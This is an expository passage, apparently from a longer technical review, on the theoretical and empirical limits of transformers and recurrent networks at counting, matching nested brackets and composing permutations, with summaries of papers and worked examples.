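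Yehudai and colleagues also describe a method without a histogram. The last position attends only to positions with the same symbol, so each of the four a's gets a weight of 1/4. A marker on the last position lets the head read that weight, and the feed-forward network turns 1/4 into 4. The hard part is computing $1/x$. A ReLU network approximates this function with straight pieces, and each piece can stay within 1/2 of the right answer for only a few successive counts. Counting to $n$ therefore takes a number of pieces proportional to $n$, which requires a width proportional to $n$ in a network with one hidden layer. Extra layers produce more pieces per unit, but a network of fixed size still has a largest count that it can recover.

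The parity constructions can be adapted to avoid both problems. The three-layer network of Kozachinskiy and Steifer already finds position $k$, where $k$ is the number of ones. If its last layer output that position's index instead of the index's parity, the network would return $k$, given a large enough multiplier on the attention scores. A transformer with a fixed number of weights can therefore count exactly, though this construction does not limit the precision it needs.

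In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) identify two mechanisms in small transformers trained to count how often each item occurs in a sequence. A later version of the paper, *Counting in Small Transformers*, calls them inventory-based and relation-based counting. Vocabulary size, vector size and the capacity of the feed-forward layer affect which one a model can use.

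### C-RASP: programs made of prefix counts

Many questions about counts need no multiplication by the length. To decide whether a string has more a's than b's, a transformer can compare 4/9 with 2/9, since both fractions have the same denominator. C-RASP builds on such comparisons. Its basic operation counts, at each position $i$, the positions up to $i$ that satisfy some condition. A program can add and compare these counts, combine the results with AND, OR and NOT, and use them as conditions in further counts. This is the majority program on the example string:

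| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | a | b | b | a | c | c | d | a |
| Number of a's so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Number of b's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| More a's than b's? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The entry at the last position is the answer. A transformer with causal masking can carry out the program line by line. At position 4, for example, one head computes 2/4 for a and another computes 2/4 for b, and the feed-forward network checks whether the difference is positive. Two unequal counts at position $i$ give fractions at least $1/i$ apart, so a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ is enough.

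A C-RASP program has a fixed set of possible outputs. It can compute whether a string has more a's than b's, but it cannot have a separate output token for every possible count, because the number of possible counts grows with the string's length.

In 2025 Xinting Huang, Michael Hahn and co-authors connected C-RASP to length generalization. They considered an idealized learner that is given every string up to some length. Among the transformers that are correct on all of these strings, it picks one that is nearly the simplest by a measure that includes the size of the weights. If the task has a C-RASP program and the training length is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on strings up to twice as long. Parity has no C-RASP program, which fits the failures of transformers trained on it. The theorem does not cover real training, which uses a sample of strings and may not end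 near the simplest solution.

Transformers can compute more about counts than C-RASP can express. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that C-RASP can express only linear conditions, such as $\#a + \#b > 2\,\#c$ (where $\#a$ is the number of a's), and conditions on remainders. They also prove that transformers without position codes can test any polynomial inequality in the counts, because repeated averaging can multiply.

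Suppose the question is whether $\#a \cdot \#d > \#b$ in the example string, where the left side is $4 \cdot 1$ and the right side is 2. The network adds an end marker, which makes ten positions, and proceeds as follows:

1. One head averages over all positions and returns 4/10 for a and 2/10 for b.
2. Each position with a d keeps the value 4/10, and every other position sets it to 0. A ReLU unit does this by computing $\max(0,\, y - (1-u))$, where $y$ is the value and $u$ is 1 at a d and 0 elsewhere. The end marker keeps the value 2/10 in the same way.
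3. The next layer averages again and returns 4/100 and 2/100. The feed-forward network compares them, and the answer is yes.

Each further factor in a product takes one more layer. *NoPE*, an earlier version of this work by Köcher, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, shows that one layer without position codes, using hard attention that averages over ties, can test only linear inequalities. The simple counter machines described above can also test only linear conditions and remainders, so a two-layer transformer can decide some questions about counts that they cannot.

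Sälzer and colleagues prove that the same kind of hard attention still cannot compute parity without position codes, because it can then compute only combinations of polynomial inequalities. On strings made up entirely of a's, each inequality depends only on the length. A polynomial in one variable changes sign finitely many times, so the answer is constant beyond some length, whereas parity keeps alternating.

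Sälzer and colleagues also trained transformers to decide whether $\#b \le (\#a)^k$ for $k$ from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on strings of up to 500 symbols and 94% to 97% on strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols. They conclude that C-RASP describes only part of what transformers learn efficiently.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. With $k=5$, a string with three a's can have at most 243 b's and one with four can have 1,024, so on the longer test strings the condition is equivalent to "at least four a's", which C-RASP can express. The 94% accuracy on longer strings also falls well short of exact computation.

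### When the vocabulary outgrows the vectors

The histogram method gives each of the $m$ symbols in the vocabulary its own direction in a $d$-dimensional space, which works if $d$ is at least $m$. The published version of *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp change in difficulty at this threshold.

If $m$ is at least $2d$, some two symbols must have unit vectors whose inner product is at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ in absolute value. Suppose half of a string consists of one of these symbols and half of the other. The histogram method, which measures a count by an inner product, then counts part of the wrong half. Its error is at least

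$$\frac{n}{2\sqrt{2d-1}}$$

Yehudai and colleagues give the error as at least $0.25\sqrt{n}$, but they get this by setting $n = d$. For a fixed network, the error grows in proportion to the sequence length. With $d=64$ and 1,000 symbols, it is at least 44.

This result limits only the histogram method. Another bound applies to every one-layer transformer, but for a harder task, reporting the count of the most frequent symbol. Its proof treats the transformer's computation as an exchange of messages between two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a list of $n$ bits and want to know whether both lists have a 1 in the same place. In the worst case they must exchange at least $n$ bits.

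Suppose Alice holds 101 and Bob holds 011. Each of them writes the symbol $s_j$ for a 1 in place $j$. For a 0 in place $j$, Alice writes $y_j$ and Bob writes $z_j$. Alice's part of the string is then $s_1 y_2 s_3$ and Bob's is $z_1 s_2 s_3$. The symbol $s_3$ occurs twice because both lists have a 1 in place 3. If the lists had no 1 in the same place, no symbol would occur twice, so Alice and Bob can work out whether their lists share a 1 from the count of the most frequent symbol.

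If a one-layer transformer could find that count, Alice and Bob could run it together. Each attention average is a sum over Alice's symbols plus a sum over Bob's, so Alice can send her partial sums and Bob can finish the computation. For $h$ heads with $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, her message takes about $dph$ bits. Since they must exchange at least $n$ bits, $dph$ must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of $m$ and $n$. This bound holds for feed-forward networks of any size and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

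The proof does not extend to two layers, because each position could measure the frequency of its own symbol in the first layer and attend to the most frequent symbol in the second. The bound also allows several heads and higher precision to make up for a small $d$, so it does not show that the threshold is exactly $d=m$.

The 2026 version adds a bound for deeper networks. It assumes that the embedding vectors have length at most $R$ and that the network's output changes by at most $K$ times any change in an embedding. Consider a string of $N$ copies of one symbol, followed by a question about either the same symbol or another. The right answers are $N$ and 0. If two symbols have embeddings a distance $\delta$ apart, the two outputs differ by at most $K\delta$, so one of them is wrong by at least $(N-K\delta)/2$. Balls of radius $\delta/2$ around the $m$ embeddings fit without overlap into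 a ball of radius $R+\delta/2$, and comparing volumes gives $\delta \le 2R/(m^{1/d}-1)$. For some input the error is therefore at least

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{KR}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

With $d$ fixed, $m^{1/d}$ grows with the vocabulary, so the subtracted term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches $N/2$, which is as bad as always answering $N/2$.

This formula does not produce a threshold at $d=m$ either. Two vectors of length at most $R$ are never more than $2R$ apart, so the volume argument improves on this bound only if $m^{1/d}$ exceeds 2. For $d=64$ that requires more than $10^{19}$ symbols. Even with two symbols, the $2R$ bound implies an error of at least $N/2-KR$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases. The main obstacle in this theorem is the fixed $K$, because a network whose output can change only by a bounded amount cannot output both 0 and an arbitrarily large $N$. A large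 enough vocabulary raises the lower bound on the error further.

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with $d$ of 16, 32 and 64 on strings of 50 to 200 symbols, with vocabularies of 16 to 512. The error rose steadily with the vocabulary until the networks did no better than always guessing $n/m$. A larger $d$, more layers and more heads all delayed this.

Networks trained on strings of 50 symbols also failed as soon as the test strings were longer. They learned a separate vector for each position, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond 50, so the test provides little evidence about their ability to count.

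They also asked four pretrained models of two to four billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 Mini) how often a number occurred in a list, and required an immediate answer. All four made larger errors on longer lists. Qwen and Phi, whose training included more code, mathematics or logic, did much better than the other two. The dimension threshold cannot explain these errors, because the lists had at most 30 entries and 8 different numbers, far fewer than the models' vectors have dimensions.

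A network of fixed size also has a fixed vocabulary, because its weights include a separate vector for each symbol. The threshold therefore describes how large a network must be for a given vocabulary, and it does not prevent a wide enough network from counting in strings of any length.

### What training finds

Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained networks to write, after each symbol, how many they had read so far. They tested whether a network that had counted up to 50 items could count 51, which also requires it to know the word "51". Transformers that were shown the number words in order learned to recite them perfectly but still scored 0% on counts beyond the training range.

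Chang and Bisk then began each sequence with a number, and the network had to count up from it. After "30", for example, the first symbol counts as 31. Training then covers all the number words, but never more items than the training limit. They also tested counting modulo 10, which starts again at 0 after 9, and a selective task with up to ten different symbols, each with its own count. The table gives the accuracy of four-layer transformers on sequences longer than any in training, for five ways of encoding position.

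| Task | No position code | Sine waves | Learned vectors | Rotary | One number per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number words in order only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Start from a given number | 46% | 49% | 52% | 99% | 84% |
| Modulo 10 | 12% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| Selective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 98% |

No position code works for every task. Rotary codes, which represent the distance between two positions as an angle, are best at continuing from a given number and among the worst at the other two tasks that some transformers solved. The figures are optimistic because each is the best result from five training runs, with each run measured at its best point. In the selective task, no symbol occurred more than ten times, even in the long sequences, so a network could succeed without counting past ten.

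Older recurrent networks, including the LSTM, succeeded on every task. Newer recurrent designs, which simplify the update so that training can run in parallel, did worse. The LSTM's success matches the theory of counter machines, since an LSTM can learn to add 1 and repeat that step as often as the input requires. A transformer has to compute the count from averages and position codes, and what it learns depends on which position code it uses.

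### How far language models count

Dai and Fan tested large language models in the same way in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026). They gave 126 model variants a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many letters there were. The models could not use tools, because a short program can count such a row at any length. The test began at around 32 items and moved to longer rows as long as the average error stayed below 5% of the length. Dai and Fan call the longest length at which a model passes its Stable Counting Capacity. Passing does not require exact counts, since at 32 items the average error can be just under 1.6.

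Every model counted mostly correctly up to a limit far below the length of text it can accept. Beyond that limit, the answers jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. The open model Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items and then kept answering 60, and later 100. Variants that reason before answering often used several times as many tokens, with little or no gain in accuracy.

In a second task, each record contained a key and a path of nested brackets. The model had to count the records whose key matched the innermost item of the path. The best model stayed within the 5% criterion up to 416 matches and then failed in the same way.

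A later version, Dai and Fan's *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026), uses a stricter measure, the length up to which a model gives the exact count more than half the time. Across 205 models, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, reached by Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 and Claude Opus 5 at most 179. The newest models covered include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

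For 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, the median change in the limit with reasoning was zero, and reasoning used 224 times as many tokens. In 247 of 697 wrong answers with visible reasoning, the model had written out the row or a numbered list and counted from that text, which did not match the prompt.

### Whether the limit shows an absence of rules

In May, Dai and Fan concluded that models do not apply a stable counting rule. In their account, a model has a finite number of count-like internal states, comparable to fingers, and guesses once it has used them all.

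The abruptness of the failure supports part of this. Accuracy typically falls from above 80% to below 20% as the number of items grows by no more than a tenth of the limit. If a model had a 1% chance of missing each item, its accuracy would fall slowly, to about 60% at 50 items and 37% at 100. The limit also depends on the notation, although a rule for adding 1 per item should not. Claude Sonnet 5 counted letters up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did.

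A model that fails to count past some limit may still follow an exact rule below it. A three-digit odometer, for example, follows a rule exactly and fails at 1,000. Determining whether a model follows such a rule requires examining what happens inside it below the limit.

Dai and Fan's May paper examined counting in Gemma 3 27B. They found that the model's internal state vector moved along a straight line as the count rose, and that this pattern broke down at the length where the answers went wrong. Moving the state back to where it should have been did not reliably restore the right answer.

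Their later experiments on six open models point more towards a running total, though an unreliable one. They replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items in one row with the corresponding states from another row, then added more items. A model that keeps a running total would continue from the other row's count. gpt-oss-20b did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18.

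Some models also appear to compute the right count but fail to output it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) studied Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models that miscount repeated words. A linear formula recovered the correct count from every layer after the input embedding, even where the wrong answer was already forming. A late feed-forward block then replaced the correct count with a fixed wrong answer. Removing that block changed the wrong answer, so the block contributes to the error.

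In a row of identical items, the count equals the length, so the formula behind such a readout may be measuring length instead. Dai and Fan therefore mixed the target with other symbols and found that count and length lie along separate directions. Past the limit, the readout in their six models was no longer exact, but in the early layers it still rose with the true count.

The errors of Gemini 3.7 Flash also fit poorly with the idea that the model runs out of states. In one scan, 32 of its 47 wrong answers past the limit were exactly 100 too low. When asked only for the last digit of the count, the model was right in 233 of 240 tests with up to 479 items, although its limit for the whole number was 367. The model reasons before it answers, so it may lose the hundred in its reasoning text.

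The limit also does not extend to rules in general. Claude Sonnet 5, which counted to 89, followed chains of up to 299 links in which each word pointed to the next. GPT-5.6 Terra counted to 115 but ran a four-state automaton for 320 steps with 97% accuracy. Every step in these tasks has its own word, so a model can write down its place and find it again. It cannot do this in a row of identical letters, which would explain why written reasoning helps so little with counting them. This does not explain all the errors, because open models that answered immediately did even worse when other symbols stood between the targets.

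## Matching nested brackets

A string of brackets is correctly nested if all its brackets can be paired, each opening bracket with a later closing bracket of the same type, so that no two pairs cross. For example, `( [ ] )` is correctly nested, but `( [ ) ]` is not. Computer scientists call the set of correctly nested strings with $k$ types of bracket the Dyck-$k$ language.

The exact algorithm uses a stack, a list that changes only at its top. It pushes every opening bracket onto the stack. At a closing bracket, it pops the top item and rejects the string if the types differ or the stack was already empty. If the stack is empty after the last symbol, the string is correctly nested.

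| Step | Symbol of `( [ ] )` | Stack afterwards | Symbol of `( [ ) ]` | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` |
| 2 | `[` | `( [` | `[` | `( [` |
| 3 | `]` | `(` | `)` | top is `[`: reject |
| 4 | `)` | empty: accept | | |

With one type of bracket, all items on the stack are the same, so only its height matters. A single counter can replace the stack, going up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. The string is correct if the counter never falls below zero and ends at zero.

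Counters are not enough to match two types of brackets. A machine with a separate counter for each type would wrongly accept `( [ ) ]`, because the round brackets balance and so do the square ones. The machine has to remember the order in which the brackets opened.

### How much a left-to-right machine must remember

There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ opening brackets of two types, and each has exactly one sequence of $n$ closing brackets that completes it, as `] )` completes `( [`. A machine that reads from left to right must be in a different state after each string. If two strings led to the same state, the machine would give the same answer for both when they were followed by a closing sequence that completes only one of them. The machine therefore needs at least $2^n$ states, or $n$ bits of memory.

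With one type of bracket, a recurrent network only has to count the open brackets, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits for an input of length $n$. A second type makes the task much harder, because the network must also remember the order in which the brackets were opened. In both cases, a state with a fixed number of bits fails once the nesting is deep enough.

If the nesting depth has a limit $m$, a fixed-size state can be large enough. There are $k^m$ possible stacks of full height, so the machine needs at least $m \log_2 k$ bits. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) proved in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* that recurrent networks can predict which symbols may come next using memory within a constant factor of this minimum. They were interested in human language, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep.

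A standard way to build such a network gives every possible stack its own unit. With 100,000 types and a depth of three, this takes about $10^{20}$ units. Hewitt and colleagues' LSTM needs

$$3m\lceil \log_2 k\rceil - m$$

units, which is 150 in the same case. It divides its memory into $m$ slots, with the bottom of the stack in the first. At an opening bracket, the factor $i_t$ in the LSTM's update rule is 1 only for the first empty slot, so the new item goes there. At a closing bracket, the factor $f_t$ is 0 for the last full slot, which erases it. A third factor, the output gate, hides everything except the top item, from which the network determines the one type of closing bracket that may follow.

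Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of exactly this size, with 2 to 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of three or five. After 20 million training symbols, the error in predicting closing brackets was below $10^{-4}$ on strings up to twice as long as any in training. With many types, the training data contained only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks had not simply memorized them one by one. The test strings stayed within the depth limit because the counting argument rules out success at unlimited depth.

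### Matching all brackets in parallel

The counting argument assumes that all information about the earlier symbols passes through one fixed-size state. It does not apply to a transformer, which can attend to every earlier symbol when it reaches a closing bracket. But the transformer must find each bracket's partner in a constant number of layers.

The depth at each position makes this possible. Let $d_i$ be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to and including position $i$. A string is correct if it passes three tests:

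1. No $d_i$ is negative.
2. The last $d_i$ is zero.
3. For every closing bracket at position $i$, the latest earlier opening bracket with depth $d_i + 1$ has the same type.

Both example strings have the depths 1, 2, 1, 0. In `( [ ) ]`, the closing round bracket at position 3 has depth 1, so its partner is the latest opening bracket with depth 2. That is the square bracket at position 2, so the types differ and the string fails. In `( [ ] )`, the same rule pairs position 3 with position 2 and position 4 with position 1, and the types agree.

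The third test finds the right partner because the depth changes by one at each step. If the depth had dropped to $d_i$ and risen again before position $i$, there would be a later opening bracket with depth $d_i + 1$.

A circuit can run all three tests at once. Majority gates compute every $d_i$. For each pair of positions, a few more gates check whether the two brackets are partners and whether their types differ, and one final gate combines the results. There are fewer than $n^2$ pairs and the number of layers does not depend on $n$, so the problem is in TC0 for any number of bracket types.

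*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) implements this method with a transformer that has five layers and a width proportional to $\log k$. The first layer derives a position code from a start token, the next two compute $d_i$ and $d_i + 1$, the fourth lets each closing bracket attend to its partner, and the fifth checks that all tests succeeded.

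Attention computes averages, which makes the depths awkward to compare. At position $i$ it gives $d_i/i$, which is 1 at both of the first two positions of `( [ ] )`, although the depths there are 1 and 2. Layer normalization can remove the denominator. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, applies it to the vector $(x/i,\ 1/i,\ -x/i,\ -1/i)$. The result depends only on $x$, and the dot product of two such vectors is largest when their values of $x$ are equal.

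For large $x$, the margin is tiny because the normalized vectors for $x$ and $x+1$ point in almost the same direction. At $x = 1{,}000$, their product is below the maximum by a relative difference of about $5 \cdot 10^{-13}$, which is far too small for 32-bit numbers to resolve. Hayakawa and Sato assume infinitely precise numbers and leave open whether finite precision is enough for their network. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete et al., 2026) cites Hayakawa and Sato's result as showing that precision proportional to $\log n$ suffices. That is plausible in theory, since the margin shrinks only polynomially, but logarithmic precision does not make the network practical on deeply nested strings.

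Jerad and colleagues also note that a C-RASP program can match brackets of one type but not of two. Such a program can compare counts at a single position, but the third test compares the depths at two different positions. Under the C-RASP theory, transformers should therefore generalize to longer strings better with one bracket type than with several.

For parallel machines, bracket matching is a misleading stand-in for grammar in general. Researchers have often used it that way because of a theorem by Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, which says that every context-free language (a language defined by rules that replace one symbol with a string) arises from some Dyck language through two simple operations. But consider the context-free language of formulas built from true, false, AND and OR that evaluate to true. Checking the brackets of such a formula is in TC0, but evaluating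 it is among the hardest tasks in NC1, so it cannot be done in one pass if TC0 and NC1 differ.

Jerad and colleagues prove that a transformer can recognize any context-free language if it repeats some of its layers about $\log n$ times, where $n$ is the length of the string, and has on the order of $n^6$ blank symbols as extra workspace. For a string of 100 symbols, that is about a trillion blanks. The transformer uses the repeated layers and blanks to consider many ways to divide the string into parts. With brackets, the nesting depths determine the division directly.

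### Hard attention needs a depth limit

The parallel method depends on counting, which hard attention cannot do if it copies from a single position. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019; journal version 2020) proves that a transformer with this kind of attention cannot check even one type of bracket. The paper also contains the parity proof.

Hahn shows that, for any such transformer, fixing a small share of the symbols can make them attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining symbols, where $c$ does not grow with $n$. For brackets, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets, so that the depth can fall in between without becoming negative. Hahn then fixes another tenth of the symbols to attract the attention. Many of the remaining symbols do not affect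 the output but can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, so the network gives the same answer in both cases.

Hao and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their proof that this kind of attention stays within AC0, because AC0 circuits cannot check whether brackets match. To see why, take any string of $n$ round brackets and put $n$ opening brackets before it and $n$ closing brackets after it. The longer string is correctly matched exactly when the original has as many opening as closing brackets. AC0 circuits that could check brackets could therefore test whether two symbols occur equally often, which is impossible in AC0. Unlike the limit on evaluating formulas, this one needs no unproved conjecture.

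Limiting the nesting depth removes the obstacle. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao et al., 2021) describes a hard-attention transformer with $D+1$ layers that is correct on strings of any length with depth at most $D$. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on its left and right. If the nearest unmatched bracket to the right of an opening bracket is a closing bracket of the same type, the network marks both as matched and later layers skip them. If it is a closing bracket of a different type, the network marks an error.

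Each layer removes the innermost pairs. On `( [ ] )`, the first layer matches the square brackets, the second matches the round ones, and no brackets remain for the third. On `( [ ) ]`, the first layer detects that the neighbours `[` and `)` have different types. The network rejects strings deeper than $D$ because some brackets are still unmatched at the end. A larger $D$ needs more layers, so no single network of this kind works for all depths, which is consistent with Hahn's theorem.

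The network also needs precision proportional to $\log n$ to tell positions apart. Yao and colleagues prove that no hard-attention network can do the task with precision that grows more slowly, even when brackets are nested at most two deep.

Their other construction predicts the next symbol with only two layers of soft attention. The first layer computes the depth and the second finds the latest unclosed bracket. The construction stores a number of values per symbol proportional to $\log k$, whereas a recurrent network's state must grow in proportion to $D \log k$. Yao and colleagues call this a memory advantage for transformers, and in their training runs a transformer needed fewer values per symbol than an LSTM. But the transformer stores these values for all $n$ symbols, so it uses far more memory in total on long strings with shallow nesting.

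### Networks with a built-in stack

Another approach, used since the early 1990s, is to attach an actual stack to a recurrent network. To train the network, researchers replace the choice between pushing and popping with a weighted mixture of the two, so that small changes in its weights cause small changes in its output.

Li, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, brought the idea to transformers. Each position has a pointer to the symbol on top of the stack. A push moves the pointer to the current position, and a third operation leaves it unchanged. A pop removes the top item, at position $j$, and copies the pointer of position $j-1$, which marks the top of the stack just before that item was added. On `( [ ] )`, the pointers are 1, 2, 1 and 0, where 0 means the stack is empty.

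This solves bracket matching at any depth if the operations are exact, because each symbol alone determines whether to push or pop. Later layers only have to compare each closing bracket with the item that was on top one step earlier. However, each pointer depends on the one before it, so the network needs $n$ consecutive steps and loses the transformer's parallelism.

Li and colleagues trained networks on four related tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 100 symbols. The transformers in the table had no positional encoding and predicted all the answer symbols at once.

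| Task | Transformer | Transformer with stack | Recurrent network | Recurrent network with stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 55% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Carry out push and pop commands | 50% | 93% | 73% | 100% |
| Nested arithmetic modulo 5 | 30% | 34% | 76% | 91% |
| Solve an equation modulo 5 | 20% | 30% | 57% | 90% |

Leaving out the position code somewhat exaggerates the stack's benefit. With the best code that Li and colleagues tried, the plain transformer reached 79% on reversal and 71% on the commands, still well short of the version with a stack.

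The stack hardly helped with arithmetic. Li and colleagues suspect that their network cannot count modulo a number. Another limitation may matter as much. A layer pushes only the vectors it received from the layer below, so it cannot pop two numbers, add them and push the sum. Evaluating a nested expression requires this, but checking brackets does not.

In *StackTrans*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) put stacks between a transformer's layers to store the layers' results. Accuracy rose from 30% to 60% on arithmetic modulo 5, from 53% to 92% on the push and pop commands, and from 55% to 100% on reversal.

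These gains probably do not come from a stack in the usual sense. To keep training parallel, Zhang and colleagues update the stack from layer to layer at each symbol, instead of from one symbol to the next. The network in these tests had five layers, so its stacks received only about five items per symbol, too few to hold a long string. In their larger language models, the stack had 24 slots and lost anything pushed beyond the last one, so this kind of stack has a maximum depth, as a recurrent state does.

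*Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) classifies StackTrans as equivalent in power to a deterministic pushdown automaton (a finite automaton with one stack), but only for an idealized version with an exact and unlimited stack. It classifies the plain transformer as equivalent to a finite automaton. This understates the plain transformer's power if precision may grow with $\log n$, since a transformer can then check that brackets of one type match at any nesting depth, which no finite automaton can do.

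## Composing permutations: tracking a state through many changes

Five balls lie in a row, and each command in a list swaps the balls at two positions, such as 1 and 3. The task is to report the final order. In the general version, each command can be any permutation (rearrangement) of the five balls, and the task is to compose the whole list into a single permutation.

The exact algorithm stores the current order and looks up the next one in a table. Five balls have $5\cdot4\cdot3\cdot2\cdot1 = 120$ orders, and there are also 120 permutations, so the table has $120\cdot120 = 14{,}400$ entries. The algorithm does one lookup per command, however long the list is. It only has to store which of the 120 orders is current, so it is a finite automaton.

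A recurrent network of fixed size can carry out this algorithm exactly. Its state has one number $h_q$ for each order $q$, which is 1 for the current order and 0 for all others. Its input has one number $x_a$ for each command $a$, which is 1 for the present command and 0 for all others. For each pair of an order $q$ and a command $a$, one ReLU unit computes $\max(0,\,h_q + x_a - 1)$, which is 1 only if $q$ is the current order and $a$ the present command. The new value of $h_r$ is the sum of all units whose table entry is $r$. The state values and unit outputs are always 0 or 1, so rounding errors never build up.

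A transformer has to do the same work in a fixed number of layers. Counting the commands, which works for parity, does not work here because their order matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABC into BCA, but the same swaps in the opposite order turn it into CAB.

Many other tasks involve composing permutations. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the examples of a Python program that swaps entries of a list and a story in which five people trade coins. Their third example is chess, written in a notation that gives only the starting and target square of each move. With a rook and four queens side by side, a sequence of twelve legal moves swaps the rook with one of the queens. Standard notation also names the piece that moves, which may make the game easier to follow.

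### Why five objects make the task hard

In 1986 David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates solve with depth proportional to $\log n$ on inputs of length $n$. His construction turns any such circuit into a list of permutations, where a single input bit selects each entry from two options. Composing the list leaves every object in place if the circuit outputs 0, and gives a fixed cycle that moves all five objects if it outputs 1.

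An AND gate has a list $P$ for one input and a list $Q$ for the other. Its own list consists of $P$, then $Q$, then a list that undoes $P$, then a list that undoes $Q$. If either $P$ or $Q$ makes no change, the other is simply undone. If both make a change, the steps don't fully cancel, because their order matters. Suppose $P$ moves the object at position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, while $Q$ moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Together the four lists move 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is again a cycle through all five positions, so the next gate can use it in the same way.

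A NOT gate only needs an extra permutation at the end to undo the cycle, and AND and NOT can replace OR. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times as long. A circuit of depth $c\log_2 n$ therefore becomes a list of at most $n^{2c}$ permutations, which is polynomial in $n$.

The construction fails with four objects or fewer. Repeatedly combining permutations of four objects in this way (do both, then undo both) shrinks the set of possible results, until after three rounds only "no change" is left. Mathematicians call such a set solvable. With five objects, combining the 60 even permutations (those that an even number of swaps can produce) in the same way gives all 60 again, so the gates can be nested to any depth.

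*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that, because of the TC0 limit, a fixed-size transformer can compose any number of permutations of five objects in a single pass only if TC0 equals NC1, which nobody has disproved.

Permutations of three objects are easier to compose. Each is an optional swap of the first two objects followed by a rotation of 0, 1 or 2 places. It is enough to track whether the number of swaps so far is odd and to add up the rotations modulo 3, subtracting instead of adding wherever that number is odd. Both can be found by counting, so constant-depth threshold circuits can compute them.

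### Eight permutations in three rounds

With five balls, a network can still save many steps by grouping commands. The effect of commands 5 to 8 does not depend on the order in which commands 1 to 4 leave the balls, so a network can work out both halves at once and then combine them. The table shows this for eight swaps, where each result is the order that a block of commands produces from the row ABCDE.

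| Round | Results |
|---|---|
| Commands | 1↔2, 2↔3, 4↔5, 1↔3, 3↔4, 2↔5, 1↔2, 4↔5 |
| 1 | Commands 1–2: BCADE; 3–4: CBAED; 5–6: AEDCB; 7–8: BACED |
| 2 | Commands 1–4: ACBED; 5–8: EADBC |
| 3 | Commands 1–8: DAECB |

In the last round, EADBC serves as an instruction to take the fifth item, then the first, fourth, second and third. Applying it to ACBED gives DAECB, the same order that results from making the eight swaps one by one.

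Each round of pairing halves the number of blocks, so a thousand permutations take ten rounds and a million take twenty. A transformer can do one round per layer. In layer $r$, each position attends to the position $2^{r-1}$ places earlier, and the feed-forward network composes the two results. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite automaton, with a width that depends only on the number of states. They call such solutions shortcuts because the network has far fewer layers than the automaton has steps. A network with a fixed number of layers can still handle sequences only up to a certain length, since twelve rounds cover only 4,096 permutations.

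For solvable automata, Liu and colleagues construct shortcuts whose number of layers does not grow with the input length. Their construction uses a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that any finite automaton can be split into a chain of simpler ones that either permute their states or reset them. In a solvable automaton, the permuting parts are counters modulo some number, and one attention layer can count by averaging. But the feed-forward network stores the remainder of every possible count, so its width grows in proportion to the input length and the network as a whole does not have a fixed size.

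### What trained transformers do

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of length 100. For every automaton, including the one for permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same length. The networks trained on at most a million sequences, far too few to memorize the task. On longer sequences, which were tested only for parity and bracket matching, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply, while an LSTM's stayed perfect. For parity, accuracy also fell at the training length when the test strings had unusual numbers of ones. A network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd would be expected to fail in this way.

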